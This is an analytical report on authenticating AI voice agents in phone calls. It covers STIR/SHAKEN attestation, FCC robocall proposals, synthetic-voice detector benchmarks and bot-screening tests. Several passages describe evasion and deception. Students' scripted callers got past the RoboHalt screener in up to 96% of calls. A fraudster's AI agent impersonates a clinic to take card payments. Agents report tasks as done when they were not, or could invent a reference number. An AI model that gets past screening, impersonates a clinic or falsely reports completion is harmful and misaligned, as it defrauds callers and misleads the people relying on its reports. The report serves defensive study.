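A verification gate doesn't prevent false success. The same agents respected the gate in 99.0% of graded calls but made the correct account changes in only 54.8%. In 44.4% of calls, they protected the account from unverified callers but failed to make the correct changes. The model itself had to choose the right change, enter the right details and carry it out.

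Background television lowered completion the most, from 38.7% on a clean line to 8.6%, and nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with a television playing behind the caller. Some agents answered the broadcast, and others stopped talking because of it. Street noise made no clear difference, probably because it contains little speech. Some systems ran without noise reduction, and different settings might have helped them. The clean-line figure is the better guide to a call between two machines, since neither has a television in the background.

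Before calculating these results, Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 calls. The grader had misjudged 60 of them and the platform had lost 37. In the other 305, the caller had not followed its instructions, for example by skipping a request or hanging up while the agent was working. The exclusions raised overall completion from 27.2% to 29.1% and did not change the order of the five best systems.

It makes sense to exclude those 305 calls, 7% of the total, from a comparison of answering agents. But they are results for a study of calls between agents, because a voice agent made the mistakes. Vapi's system was affected most, losing 85 of its 300 calls to caller errors. While a tool was running, it filled the wait with stock phrases meant to reassure a person, and the caller often responded by hanging up, although it had been instructed to wait.

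All the researchers work at Veris AI, which built the simulation platform and has an interest in showing that voice agents need this kind of testing. They have published the code for the systems they tested, so others can check the setup. The study has no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have caught more of the failures. A person can't see the company's database either, but a customer who makes the call may remember an odd answer when the next bill arrives. A clinic that sends an agent may receive only a note that the task is done.

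The calling agent therefore needs stronger evidence than a spoken assurance. It could ask the other agent to look up the record again and read out the entry, which might reveal that the change was never made. The agents could also exchange the result as data. A reference number would help if the insurer's code issued it only after the database had accepted the change. The insurer's agent could still invent a number, but the clinic would find out when it checked the number on the insurer's web portal.

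## What does STIR/SHAKEN prove about a caller?

The phone network may give the insurer's agent some evidence about the call before the clinic's agent speaks. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that phone providers use to sign and check the calling number. The name stands for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs. The United States has required it on internet-calling networks since June 2021, with exemptions for some providers.

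A valid signature proves which provider signed the call and what that provider claimed to know about its customer and the number. It doesn't prove that the claim is true, and the claim doesn't cover whether the caller is honest or even human. The system works in only one direction, so the clinic's agent gets no signature for whoever answers.

### One signed call

Suppose the clinic gets its phone service and its number from the same provider. When the clinic's agent dials the insurer, the provider receives the INVITE, identifies the customer account that sent it, and checks that it assigned the number in the From field to the clinic.

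The provider then creates a token called a PASSporT. The token contains the calling number, the called number, the time, a grade called the attestation level, and a code called the origin identifier, which can help investigators trace the call later. The provider signs the token with a secret key and puts it in the INVITE, along with the web address of a certificate that holds the matching public key.

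*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes who controls the certificates. A Governance Authority sets the policies, an administrator (currently the company iconectiv) applies them to providers that want to take part, and 11 approved organisations issue the certificates. Certificates expire, so providers have to show periodically that they are still authorised.

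The insurer's provider downloads the certificate, checks that an approved organisation issued it, and uses its public key to test the signature. The test fails if anyone has changed the number or the level along the way. Because the token includes the called number and the time, a fraudster can't easily copy it onto a different call.

The insurer's provider can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The provider doesn't always pass the attestation level on to the insurer, so the insurer's agent may answer without knowing it.

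Providers can hire another company to sign their calls. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), US rules on third-party signing took effect on 18 September 2025. The provider must still choose the attestation level itself, and the calls must be signed with its own certificate.

### What levels A, B and C mean

The attestation level records how much the signing provider says it knows. Level A, or full attestation, has three conditions:

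- The provider is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network.
- It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify them.
- It has verified the customer's association with the calling number.

Level B, or partial attestation, means the provider meets the first two conditions but hasn't verified the number. Level C, or gateway attestation, means the provider has no relationship with whoever originated the call, as when a call comes in from abroad. The standard also permits C when a provider can't meet the conditions for A or B.

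The standard lets "service provider policy" determine what counts as verifying a number, and warns that a provider's reputation may depend on how carefully it does this.

Honest callers often can't get a level A signature. If the clinic's agent runs on a software vendor's platform, the vendor may buy its phone service from a provider that didn't assign the clinic's number. That provider knows the vendor but has no record connecting the vendor to the number, so it should normally sign at level B. If the vendor bought its service through a reseller, the signing provider may know only the reseller. The FCC calls both situations a "knowledge gap".

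### A spoofed call and a correctly signed scam

Suppose a fraudster buys phone service from an honest provider and calls the insurer to ask about a patient, displaying the clinic's number. The provider can identify its customer but can't connect that customer to the number, so the correct attestation level is B, the same as for the clinic's own vendor.

Another fraudster rents a number, passes the provider's identity check, and uses an AI voice agent to phone patients. The agent claims to be from the clinic's billing office and asks for a card payment. The number isn't spoofed, because the fraudster has a right to use it. The provider assigned the number and knows its customer, so A is the correct attestation level, and everything in the token is true even if a patient loses money to the scam.

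| Call | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Clinic's agent, using a number from the signing provider | A |
| Clinic's agent, through a vendor whose provider didn't assign the number | B |
| Fraudster displaying the clinic's number | B |
| Fraudster's AI agent, using its own rented number | A |
| Any call that a US provider receives unsigned from abroad | C |

The level also doesn't show whether a person, a recording or a voice agent is speaking. The provider signs the call before the conversation starts, so all three would get the same level on the same line. The FCC has separate rules for artificial voices, which it describes as "not relevant to the discussion here" in its proposal on signatures.

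The token also doesn't show who directs the agent. At best, the origin identifier leads to a customer account, and a vendor might use one account to call for hundreds of clinics. Proving which clinic an agent acts for requires a separate credential.

When a scam call is correctly signed, investigators can still use the signature to identify the provider that put the call on the network. That provider should know who rented the number.

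### When providers choose the wrong level

In the best-known failure, in 2024, Lingo Telecom gave level A attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo's customer had certified that it had a verified association with the numbers, and Lingo relied on that instead of checking. The signatures would have passed the cryptographic test, because the test shows only that Lingo signed the calls.

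Other evidence suggests that wrong attestation levels are common. The American Bankers Association and other groups analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is an error, but a B may be correct, since it means only that the provider knows its customer. The FCC's summary of the analysis doesn't give separate figures for A and B, so it doesn't show how many of these levels were wrong.

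Invalid numbers give a clearer test, because nobody can have a right to use them. The FCC cites figures for the first half of 2025 from Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics. Certain top-tier carriers gave an A-level attestation to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while carriers outside the top tier gave one to 57%.

Some misleading signatures may not result from a provider's mistake. TNS (2026) describes fraud with SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls through them. The calls start inside a carrier's trusted network and receive an A attestation. TNS considers that attestation invalid, but the displayed number may belong to the SIM card. In that case, the attestation would be correct for the number even though the person behind the call was somewhere else.

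Providers with many robocalls also change the levels they use. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, tracks the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reports that 27% of the calls these providers signed had level A. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* puts the share at 88%. The ten providers may not have been the same in both months, which could explain part of the increase. Either way, a filter trained in November to flag level B calls would have missed most of these providers' calls in December.

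### How signatures get lost

The token travels inside a SIP message, and the older SS7 signalling has no place for it. If even one link in the clinic's call uses SS7, the token is lost there. Adei and colleagues add that tokens often disappear on internet routes too, when a provider restarts the call at the edge of its network.

The more handovers a signed call goes through, the more likely it is to lose its signature. If each of three handovers preserved the signature 80% of the time, and the losses were independent, only 51% of signed calls would arrive with their signatures.

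Current US rules require only the first intermediate provider on a route to sign a call that arrives unsigned. A call that loses its token later may therefore stay unsigned, and the insurer's provider can't tell whether it ever had one. TransNexus suspects that some providers deliberately send calls over old links to hide that they signed them. It doesn't offer direct evidence, but the FCC has the same concern.

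### Sending the token by another route

Out-of-band delivery sends the token over the internet while the call crosses the old network. If the clinic's call is about to enter an SS7 link, the provider at that point uploads the token to a database called a Call Placement Service, which stores it under the calling and called numbers and sends copies to the country's other Call Placement Services. When the call reaches the insurer's provider without a token, that provider uses the two numbers to look up the token and puts it back in the INVITE.

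The industry approved this standard in July 2021, but Adei and colleagues describe it as still in early deployment in 2025. They also object to its effect on privacy, because the databases store the tokens unencrypted and any provider with a valid certificate can retrieve tokens for calls it didn't handle. Records of who called whom can reveal a lot even without audio. Earlier researchers used them to identify someone with multiple sclerosis and a woman seeking an abortion. A database holding the clinic's calls would show which numbers the clinic phoned and when.

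Adei and colleagues designed an alternative called Sidecar. It encrypts the records so that only the providers on a call's route can read them. The records become unreadable after a set time, as long as at least one of the computers handling them follows the protocol. In tests on Amazon's cloud service, Sidecar added a fraction of a second to call set-up. No one has published a comparable test on live phone traffic.

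Both systems deliver the original token, including any mistake in it. If Lingo's calls had lost their signatures on an old link, out-of-band delivery would have restored the false A-level attestation.

The FCC proposed caller-ID authentication rules for older networks in 2025. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* explains that intermediate providers would have to pass on any authentication data they received, with exceptions for technical problems and security threats. The FCC was still describing them as proposals in May 2026.

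### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls in the newest sample arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has recorded. The share was about 39% in October 2025 and 44.4% in December 2025.

| Share of all calls received | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at level A | 30.1% | 33.8% |
| Signed at level B | 3.3% | 5.7% |
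| Signed at level C | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| All signed calls | 44.4% | 54.8% |

The three levels don't add up to the total in either month. The gap grew from 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points, and TransNexus doesn't explain it. The combined share of calls at the three levels therefore rose by less than six points, while the total rose by more than ten.

TNS found a much wider range in 2025. Among seven large carriers (AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon), 85% of traffic was signed, and 93% of those signatures were at level A. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of traffic was signed. TNS attributes the gap to small carriers' slower move to internet calling. TNS sells a service that helps them make that move, but its explanation fits how signatures get lost.

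The two companies measured different traffic. TNS separated calls between large carriers, which have mostly modernised their networks, from calls between small ones. TransNexus counted the calls that hundreds of its customers received from other providers by any route. TNS's announcement has no figure for calls between a large carrier and a small one, so its two percentages can't be combined into a national rate. TransNexus's figure may not match the national rate either, because its customers aren't a random sample of US providers.

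A missing signature is somewhat unusual on a call between two of the large companies, where 15% of traffic lacks one. Between small carriers, more than four in five calls lack one, so a provider can infer almost nothing about the caller from its absence.

### Robocalls at each level

Level A calls are less likely to be robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of level A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B, 7.8% at level C and 3.2% overall. The next table combines these rates with the share of calls at each level, assuming both sets of figures describe the same traffic.

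| Level | Calls per 10,000 received | Robocall rate | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 570 | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 800 | 7.8% | 62 |

Level A has the lowest robocall rate, but it includes so many calls that it still accounts for 39% of the robocalls in the table. A provider that trusted every A-level call would let all 54 of those robocalls through. If it instead blocked every C-level call, it would stop 62 robocalls and 738 other calls, including some from honest callers abroad. The level is therefore useful as one input to a spam filter but too weak to use alone.

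Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A-level attestation. That broadly supports TransNexus's figure of 39%, though the two figures cover different calls, and TransNexus doesn't explain how it identifies a robocall.

### What the FCC has proposed

US providers must take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but the FCC hasn't prescribed specific steps. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), adopted for public comment on 30 April, the FCC asks whether providers should collect at least a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another phone number. For high-volume customers, including businesses and foreign customers, providers might also have to record the purpose of the calls and the internet address each call will come from. The FCC also proposes to calculate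 penalties per call, so a case like Lingo's could count as 3,978 violations.

These checks could make the fraudster with the rented number easier to find. They would work less well against someone with convincing false documents, and they wouldn't change the call's correct attestation level. Legitimate voice agents that run on cloud services with changing addresses might have trouble meeting the internet-address requirement. The FCC recognises that addresses can change and asks how to deal with this.

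Providers already have to take reasonable steps to ensure that upstream providers, the companies that pass calls to them, don't send a high volume of illegal traffic. The proposal of 20 May would require them to prevent all illegal calls from upstream. They would have to collect information about each upstream company, verify it, check that the company follows the rules, monitor its traffic, and refuse or end service if the company was a likely source of illegal calls. The information would include a real business address, everyone who owns 10% or more of the company, and any investigations in the past five years.

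Checking providers is easier than checking every caller. The FCC counts 471 million retail phone connections in the US but only 10,872 providers in its Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies must register before other providers may accept their calls. Illegal calls also seem to be concentrated among a few carriers. In an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of them.

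The same proposal would make levels A, B and C part of the FCC's own rules and define what counts as verifying a number. A provider could rely on the fact that it assigned the number itself, but a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which Lingo accepted, would no longer be enough. Providers could not deliberately give a call too high or too low a level, or sell better levels to customers. They would also have to refuse unsigned calls that arrive over SIP.

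A delegate certificate could also help the honest vendor. The company that assigned the clinic's number would issue a certificate showing that the vendor may use the number, and the vendor would present it to the provider placing the call, which could then sign the call at level A. The FCC suggests this mainly for companies that provide phone service, and asks whether other businesses should be able to use it. If many honest callers moved from level B to level A, a B would become a stronger warning of spoofing than it is now.

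Stricter definitions will help only if someone enforces them. The Governance Authority can withdraw a provider's permission to sign, but the FCC reports that the Authority has done so permanently on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has also acted after FCC enforcement, and some providers corrected their signing practices after complaints. The FCC wants the Authority to collect evidence from call-tracing and analytics companies instead of waiting for formal complaints.

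### Which proposals have become rules

The proposals on customers, upstream providers and attestation don't appear to have become rules by early December 2026. In July, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) still described the customer and upstream-provider measures as proposals and added more for the database. State attorneys general were still sending suggestions on the database in November, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

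| Measure | Latest step found | In the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for hiring another company to sign calls | In force since 18 September 2025 | Yes |
| Conditions for internet-calling providers' direct access to numbers | Adopted in December 2025, with more in November 2026 | Yes |
| Authentication on older networks | Proposed in 2025 | No |
| Detailed customer checks | Opened for comment on 30 April 2026 | No |
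| Upstream-provider checks and stricter attestation | Proposed on 20 May 2026 | No |
| Stricter registration in the robocall database | Proposed on 22 July 2026 | No |

In December 2025, the FCC (2025) extended its robocall, public-safety and national-security certifications to more internet-calling providers that get phone numbers directly. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that these providers will also need new security certifications. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, dates the vote to 19 November and adds that it bars several Chinese telecom companies from getting numbers directly. These rules control who can get numbers, but they don't define when a call should get an A-level attestation.

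The FCC can act against providers under its existing rules. On 2 September 2026, it removed 14 companies from the database and gave other providers two days to start blocking those companies' calls (FCC, 2026).

The upstream-provider rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and providers would then have another six months to review the companies they already serve. If the FCC published final rules in January 2027, those reviews could continue until July 2028.

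### Countries with other systems

Canada has required STIR/SHAKEN since November 2021, and France also requires it. China published its own caller-identification standard in April 2024, with a start date of 1 November that year. Altwlkany and colleagues describe the Chinese standard as an alternative to STIR/SHAKEN but give no results for it.

Chile uses phone number prefixes to show the purpose of a call. Since August 2025, commercial calls there must come from numbers starting with 600 if the person has an existing relationship with the company, or 809 if the call is unsolicited. People can recognise these prefixes without special equipment, while a STIR/SHAKEN attestation level may never reach the phone. But the prefix doesn't prove who is calling, and a fraudster who ignores the rule can call from an ordinary number.

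Altwlkany and colleagues recorded calls to more than 100,000 decoy numbers around the world and concluded that robocalls are a much more serious problem in the US than elsewhere. They judge that STIR/SHAKEN has not been effective. The comparison can't show how many robocalls the US would receive without STIR/SHAKEN, and fraudsters may prefer American targets for unrelated reasons.

They also point out that the system can't fully authenticate calls from abroad. In Japan, international calls made up about 70% of fraud calls in 2024 and 80% in the first half of 2025. If a country with similar figures signed only its domestic calls, most fraud calls would arrive with level C attestation at best.

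## Can the receiving side tell that a caller is a machine?

A valid signature identifies the provider that signed a call, but not who or what is speaking. The insurer's system has to work that out during the call, either by questioning the caller or analysing the sound. Employees can't do it reliably by ear. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) cites research in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time.

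### Asking questions

*Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction* (Pandit, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboHalt, a call screener that tried to tell whether callers from unfamiliar numbers were human. It asked two to five ordinary questions, such as how it could help or whom the caller wanted to reach. It might also ask the caller to hold for a few seconds, repeat something or speak up. Sometimes it offered a wrong name ("Did you mean Tiffany?") and checked whether the caller said no.

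RoboHalt used small programs to judge each reply. One counted the words spoken while the caller was supposed to be on hold, and another compared the stated reason for the call with 72 typical robocall messages. Each verdict came with a confidence C and moved a running score towards "human" or "robocaller" by log(C/(1 − C)). The first reply counted for a third of that amount, the second for two-thirds and later ones in full. RoboHalt could decide once most of the verdicts agreed and the score had passed about 2.94 in either direction, a threshold chosen for a 5% error rate. The first two replies would just reach that threshold if each was judged with 95% confidence.

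Three teams of students then tried to get automated calls past the assistant.

| Automated caller | Calls that got through |
|---|---|
| Ordinary robocall recordings | 5% |
| Stock answers in random order | 9% |
| Robocall recordings that began by asking for the phone's owner by name | 13% |
| Recorded answers in a guessed order | 16% |
| Software that transcribed each question and picked a stored answer | 67% |
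| The same software with faster replies | 96% |

The software in the last two rows had no language model and needed only to recognise a few keywords. Pandit and colleagues did not try to stop callers that could really converse, because such callers were rare and expensive to build at the time, but they no longer are. RoboHalt's median conversation lasted 19 seconds, which would cost a caller about 3 to 5 cents at the Vapi and Twilio prices given earlier.

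In a study of 40 people calling through a web page, RoboHalt also wrongly blocked 13 of 160 calls (8.1%). In ten of those, the caller had stayed silent after at least one question. The rate fell to 5% on the third and fourth calls as people got used to the system, but most people calling a company won't get that practice. If the same assistant answered calls today, a voice agent might well pass more often than a confused first-time human caller.

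In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) asked callers to make unusual sounds rather than give sensible answers, for example by whispering, cupping a hand over their mouth, or clapping while talking. The aim was to detect human impostors who use software to convert their voice into someone else's during the call. Such software handles odd sounds less well than normal speech.

The challenges raised a detector's score from 56.0% to 88.7%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means that every fake ranks as more suspicious than every real voice. On a smaller and harder set of recordings, people alone classified 72.6% correctly and the machine alone 87.7%. When people decided but passed the cases they were unsure about to the machine, 84.5% were correct. This was slightly worse than the machine alone, but the researchers still preferred to keep a person involved.

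These challenges can go out of date quickly. The newer voice converter in Mittal's test defeated six of the nine challenges from an earlier study. The test also didn't include AI voice agents, which have no human voice to convert. An agent asked to whisper might fail, or it might decline, as many people would if their bank made such a request.

### What a detector measures

A synthetic-voice detector looks for traces that speech generators leave in the sound. Many come from the vocoder, the last stage of a generator, which produces the sound wave. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that successful detection often relies on traces above 8 kHz, far beyond the range of a traditional phone line. On a call, the detector has to use indirect evidence, such as how energy is divided between frequency bands, which also varies naturally from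 person to person.

*SONAR* (2025) measured the effect by removing more and more of the high frequencies. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. The rate rose from about 6% with sound sampled 16,000 times a second towards 50%, which is guessing, at 4,000. Phone sound, at 8,000, is in between. Retraining the detector on sound with the same high frequencies removed restored most of the accuracy.

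A detector can work on phone audio if its developers prepare it for that. *SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.05% through a simulated phone channel and 1.25% on full-quality sound. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so the phone channel may not explain the whole difference.

### Tests on phone calls

The most realistic test on phone calls comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). Eighty people in different countries made legitimate and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, choosing their own speech generator for the fraudulent ones. The calls produced 1,143 segments of real speech and 1,120 of synthetic speech. Some callers fed the synthetic voice directly into the phone, and others played it through a loudspeaker.

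When set to wrongly flag 1% of real speech, the best overall model missed 11.8% of the synthetic speech that callers fed in directly and 23.7% of the synthetic speech they played through loudspeakers. The 11.8% figure is more relevant to AI voice agents because they don't need a loudspeaker.

A detector's training data mattered more than its size. A small detector whose training data included speech sent through phone calls did better than detectors about 90 times its size that were trained only on standard research recordings. Buyers should therefore ask what data a detector was trained on.

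*Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy* (Male, 2026) uses the Microsoft study to show how badly laboratory results hold up, comparing an equal error rate under 5% in the laboratory with the 23.7% of fakes missed on real calls. The phone network does make detection harder, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because the two figures are different measures. With 1% of real speech wrongly flagged in both cases, the same model missed 15.3% of fakes in the laboratory. It missed more than that on loudspeaker calls but fewer on direct ones.

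Microsoft built both the detectors and the test, and independent results on phone audio are scarce. In the *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025), where outside teams submitted detectors, phone processing significantly lowered accuracy. Old phone recordings of real people were also hard, and one team scored only 0.69 on them, where 0.5 is guessing. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, has prepared phone versions of its detector benchmark, including one with G.711, but according to Selvarajan and colleagues it had published no results for them by its October 2026 ranking.

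### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar people

Although the Podonos ranking doesn't use phone audio, it still gives a useful idea of how much commercial products differ. It uses 4,524 short English clips, half real and half synthetic, and keeps the answers secret.

| Detector | Real voices wrongly flagged | Synthetic voices missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% |
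| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

These figures come from the October release as reproduced by Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* lists the same figures for Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender in an earlier release, so those results weren't new in October. Podonos has also done work for Resemble AI, another company in the ranking. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* reports that Reality Defender's system rejected clips shorter than 1.5 seconds, so its figures cover only the clips it accepted.

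A detector that does well on one set of recordings may do worse on another. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the model that won the Podonos ranking wrongly flagged 4.9% of 755 real recordings of two speakers in another test, compared with about 0.1% in the ranking.

*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) found that research detectors also do worse on unfamiliar sources. The best detector had an equal error rate of 0.021% on familiar sources. But the neural detectors in the comparison wrongly flagged 9.3% to 28.2% of human recordings from a new source as synthetic. The paper's own detector flagged only 1.6% of those recordings, but it missed 17.5% of the speech from one unfamiliar generator, Qwen3-TTS.

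New voice generators appear all the time, and a caller can choose any of them. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on recent generators, under conditions including background chatter and a phone-like sampling rate. According to *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026), most of the detectors did about as well as guessing or worse once the sound had been altered.

Reality Defender claims, according to McConvey, that its sound analysis works across the full range of synthesis techniques. Published tests give buyers little reason to accept that claim from any vendor without a trial on their own calls. Matching callers against a catalogue of known synthetic voices doesn't solve the problem either. Male cites research in which systems identified the right generator about 95% of the time if it was in their reference set, but only about 45% if it wasn't. *The Effect of Telephony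 Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to identifying generators from phone audio.

The errors probably don't affect everyone equally. *DeepFense* found that detectors with high overall scores had severe biases by speaker gender, language and audio quality. In the SAFE challenge, real Arabic speech was among the hardest material to classify. A company whose detector has a low average error rate could still flag one group of customers far more often than the rest.

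### Listening to the pauses

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the voice-agent company Observe.AI, tried to avoid the problem of lost frequencies by measuring the gaps between words, since word timing survives phone compression. Synthetic speech tends to lack the pauses people take to think and breathe.

One study took the calling side and tried to work out what has answered an outgoing call. In a random sample of 1,000 answered calls from the researchers' own system, a person answered 48.1%, voicemail 44.6%, an AI system 6.9% and a phone menu 0.4%. This is a rare measurement of how often AI agents reach each other, though it covers only one company's outgoing calls. All 69 AI systems were call screeners, apparently the same product.

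Sound analysis helped little. Four of the five sound measurements differed so much between two collections of human speech that they were clearly picking up recording conditions. The fifth scored 62.4% at separating people from machines, on the same scale as Mittal's detector, while timing scored 95.2%. Timing caught 77.4% of the AI systems while wrongly flagging 5% of people.

That is promising, but the test compared only 67 AI calls with 62 human ones. It left out most people because they said fewer than four words when they picked up. The complete system, which also looked for voicemail beeps and phrases, labeled only 7 of 241 people as machines. But it identified only 16 of 35 AI screeners and mistook 18 of the other 19 for voicemail.

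An insurer could try the same method on incoming calls, where callers usually say more than "hello". The advantage would probably shrink, though, because anyone who wants to avoid detection can easily add pauses to an agent's speech.

### When almost every caller is human

As with the malicious-audio classifier, most flags can be wrong when the target is rare. For example, Reality Defender's *How a global bank defends contact centers against deepfake threats* reports that the company analysed more than 1.7 million customer calls for a bank using its product in 2024 and detected about 960 synthetic voices, or one in every 1,770 calls.

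The case study gives no false-positive rate, so the rates in this calculation are assumptions. Suppose the 960 were all the synthetic calls and the detector caught every one. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the human callers, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms, and only about 5% of its flags would be right. At 0.1%, there would be about 1,700 false alarms, and 36% of flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%.

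These assumptions favour the detector. At the 1% setting, Microsoft's model would also have missed about 113 of the 960 if it performed as well as it did in its own test on direct audio. The bank's actual rate must have been far below the 53.7% in the Podonos ranking, because a rate that high would have flagged more than 900,000 calls. Benchmarks use a product's default setting, and a bank can choose a stricter one. The case study doesn't include how many of the 960 detections anyone confirmed, or how many synthetic calls the product missed.

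Reality Defender's *How a Global Bank Mitigates Contact Center Deepfake Threats* advertises 99.99% accuracy. With 960 synthetic calls in 1.7 million, a system that never flagged a call would be 99.94% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging a detector when synthetic calls are this rare, and a buyer needs separate false-positive and miss rates.

Male puts AI bots at 3 to 5% of incoming calls across Reality Defender's customers. Brinsmead, in *Who's Really Calling?*, reports 15 to 20% at peak times at some call centres that serve other businesses. Both write for Reality Defender, and neither explains how the company counted. The next table shows why it matters how common machine callers are. The first row is calculated for a detector that catches every machine, and the others for one that catches 95%.

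| Machines among callers | Correct flags at a 1% false-positive rate | Correct flags at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the bank in 2024) | 5% | 36% |
| 2% (Male's example) | 66% | 95% |
| 15% (a busy business line) | 94% | 99% |

So the same detector could be fairly trustworthy on an insurer's line for clinics and useless on a line for patients. A phone company that screened all its customers' calls would have yet another mix of human and machine callers. Ribbon Communications has announced a detector that runs inside the phone network, with customer laboratory trials due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection*.

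Male points out that bots can get through a phone menu using only keypresses, so a detector has no sound to analyse until the menu has transferred the call to an employee.

### Block the machine or send it elsewhere?

Companies disagree about how to treat a caller they believe is a machine. Some, like the insurers that ban AI calls, refuse it. Brinsmead describes a Reality Defender customer that sends all synthetic voices, except those of agents it has approved, to a recorded message explaining that the company doesn't do business with AI agents.

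Male argues against blocking AI callers because most do routine work for real customers, such as checking eligibility or rebooking a flight. If a company refuses the agent, the customer still needs the answer and has to call again. Male would instead send these callers to a separate system where software handles their requests. That would keep employees free for human callers, and could be faster for the AI callers than waiting in the human queue.

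Companies have a good case for taking machines out of the queue that people wait in. A voice agent won't hang up out of impatience, so when many voice agents dial a call centre as it opens at nine, the people behind them may give up. Brinsmead also describes callers that use a company's phone line as free training material for someone else's AI model, and the company has no obvious reason to serve those callers at all.

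Attackers whose calls are blocked learn that the company can detect them, so they start changing their methods. Some of Reality Defender's customers therefore watch which accounts the machines ask about before blocking them.

The choice also depends on the error rate. In Male's example of a million calls a month, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of people and catches 95% of bots would flag 48,400 calls, 29,400 of them from people. Hanging up on all the flagged callers would be indefensible. Sending them to an automated lane might delay each person by only a few seconds if the lane detects the error and lets them reach an employee, but without that route it would still block them.

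Reality Defender has an interest in this argument, since routing makes a detector's mistakes easier to tolerate. But the arithmetic holds for any vendor's detector, and Male applies it to Reality Defender's own.

Neither policy separates honest callers from dishonest ones. Pindrop's figures for 2024 suggested that at least half of synthetic voices belonged to callers who weren't committing fraud, and no test for machines would catch a human fraudster. The automated lane therefore needs the same verification as any other line. Companies would have to guess less often if honest agents identified themselves as machines.

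### People who speak through a device

Some people can't speak, or can't speak clearly enough for a phone call, because of conditions such as motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy. They may type their words or select them with their eyes, and a device turns the words into synthetic speech. A detector that flags this caller as a machine because the voice is synthetic has mistaken a person for a machine. Better sound analysis can't fix that error, because the detector has already identified the voice correctly.

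Question-based tests could also exclude people who use speech devices. Typing an answer takes time, and RoboHalt tended to block callers who stayed silent. People who use these devices may also be unable to whisper or speak louder on request.

Benchmarks can hide the problem. The Podonos ranking counts every synthetic voice as a fake, so a detector would score higher for flagging a caller who uses a speech device. Neither the RoboHalt study nor *FEND* reports results for people who use these devices, so neither shows how often such callers would fail.

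The recorded refusal that Brinsmead describes would be especially bad for customers who use speech devices. They would hear that the company doesn't deal with AI agents, on a line designed to prevent a reply. An automated lane is better if the caller can reach an employee from it. The company could also note the device on the customer's account, but the note would help only if the call got far enough to identify the customer.

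A fraudster could also claim to use a speech device. The company can safely accept the claim as a reason to continue the conversation, as long as the caller must still pass the usual identity check before getting access to an account.

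## How can an AI caller disclose what it is and prove whom it acts for?

A voice agent can tell the company it calls that it is a machine. When a clinic's agent calls an insurer about a patient's scan, though, the insurer needs to know more before it discusses the patient. The agent is making three claims: that it is a machine, that it belongs to the clinic, and that someone with the right to do so authorised it to ask about the scan. Any of these can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

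| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a machine" | The agent's own statement, or a marker in its synthetic voice | It may work for a fraudster |
| "I belong to this company" | A verified caller name on a signed call, or a secret key that both companies hold | The company may have no right to this patient's details |
| "This person authorised me" | A signed permission naming the person, the agent and the task | The agent may go beyond the permission |

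If a caller says it is a machine, that is fairly good evidence that it is one. The admission can get it refused, as at Molina, and a person has little to gain by pretending to be software. A caller's denial that it is a machine is much weaker evidence. A caller who claims to belong to a clinic or to have a patient's permission may gain a lot by lying, so the insurer needs evidence that a fraudster couldn't produce just by talking.

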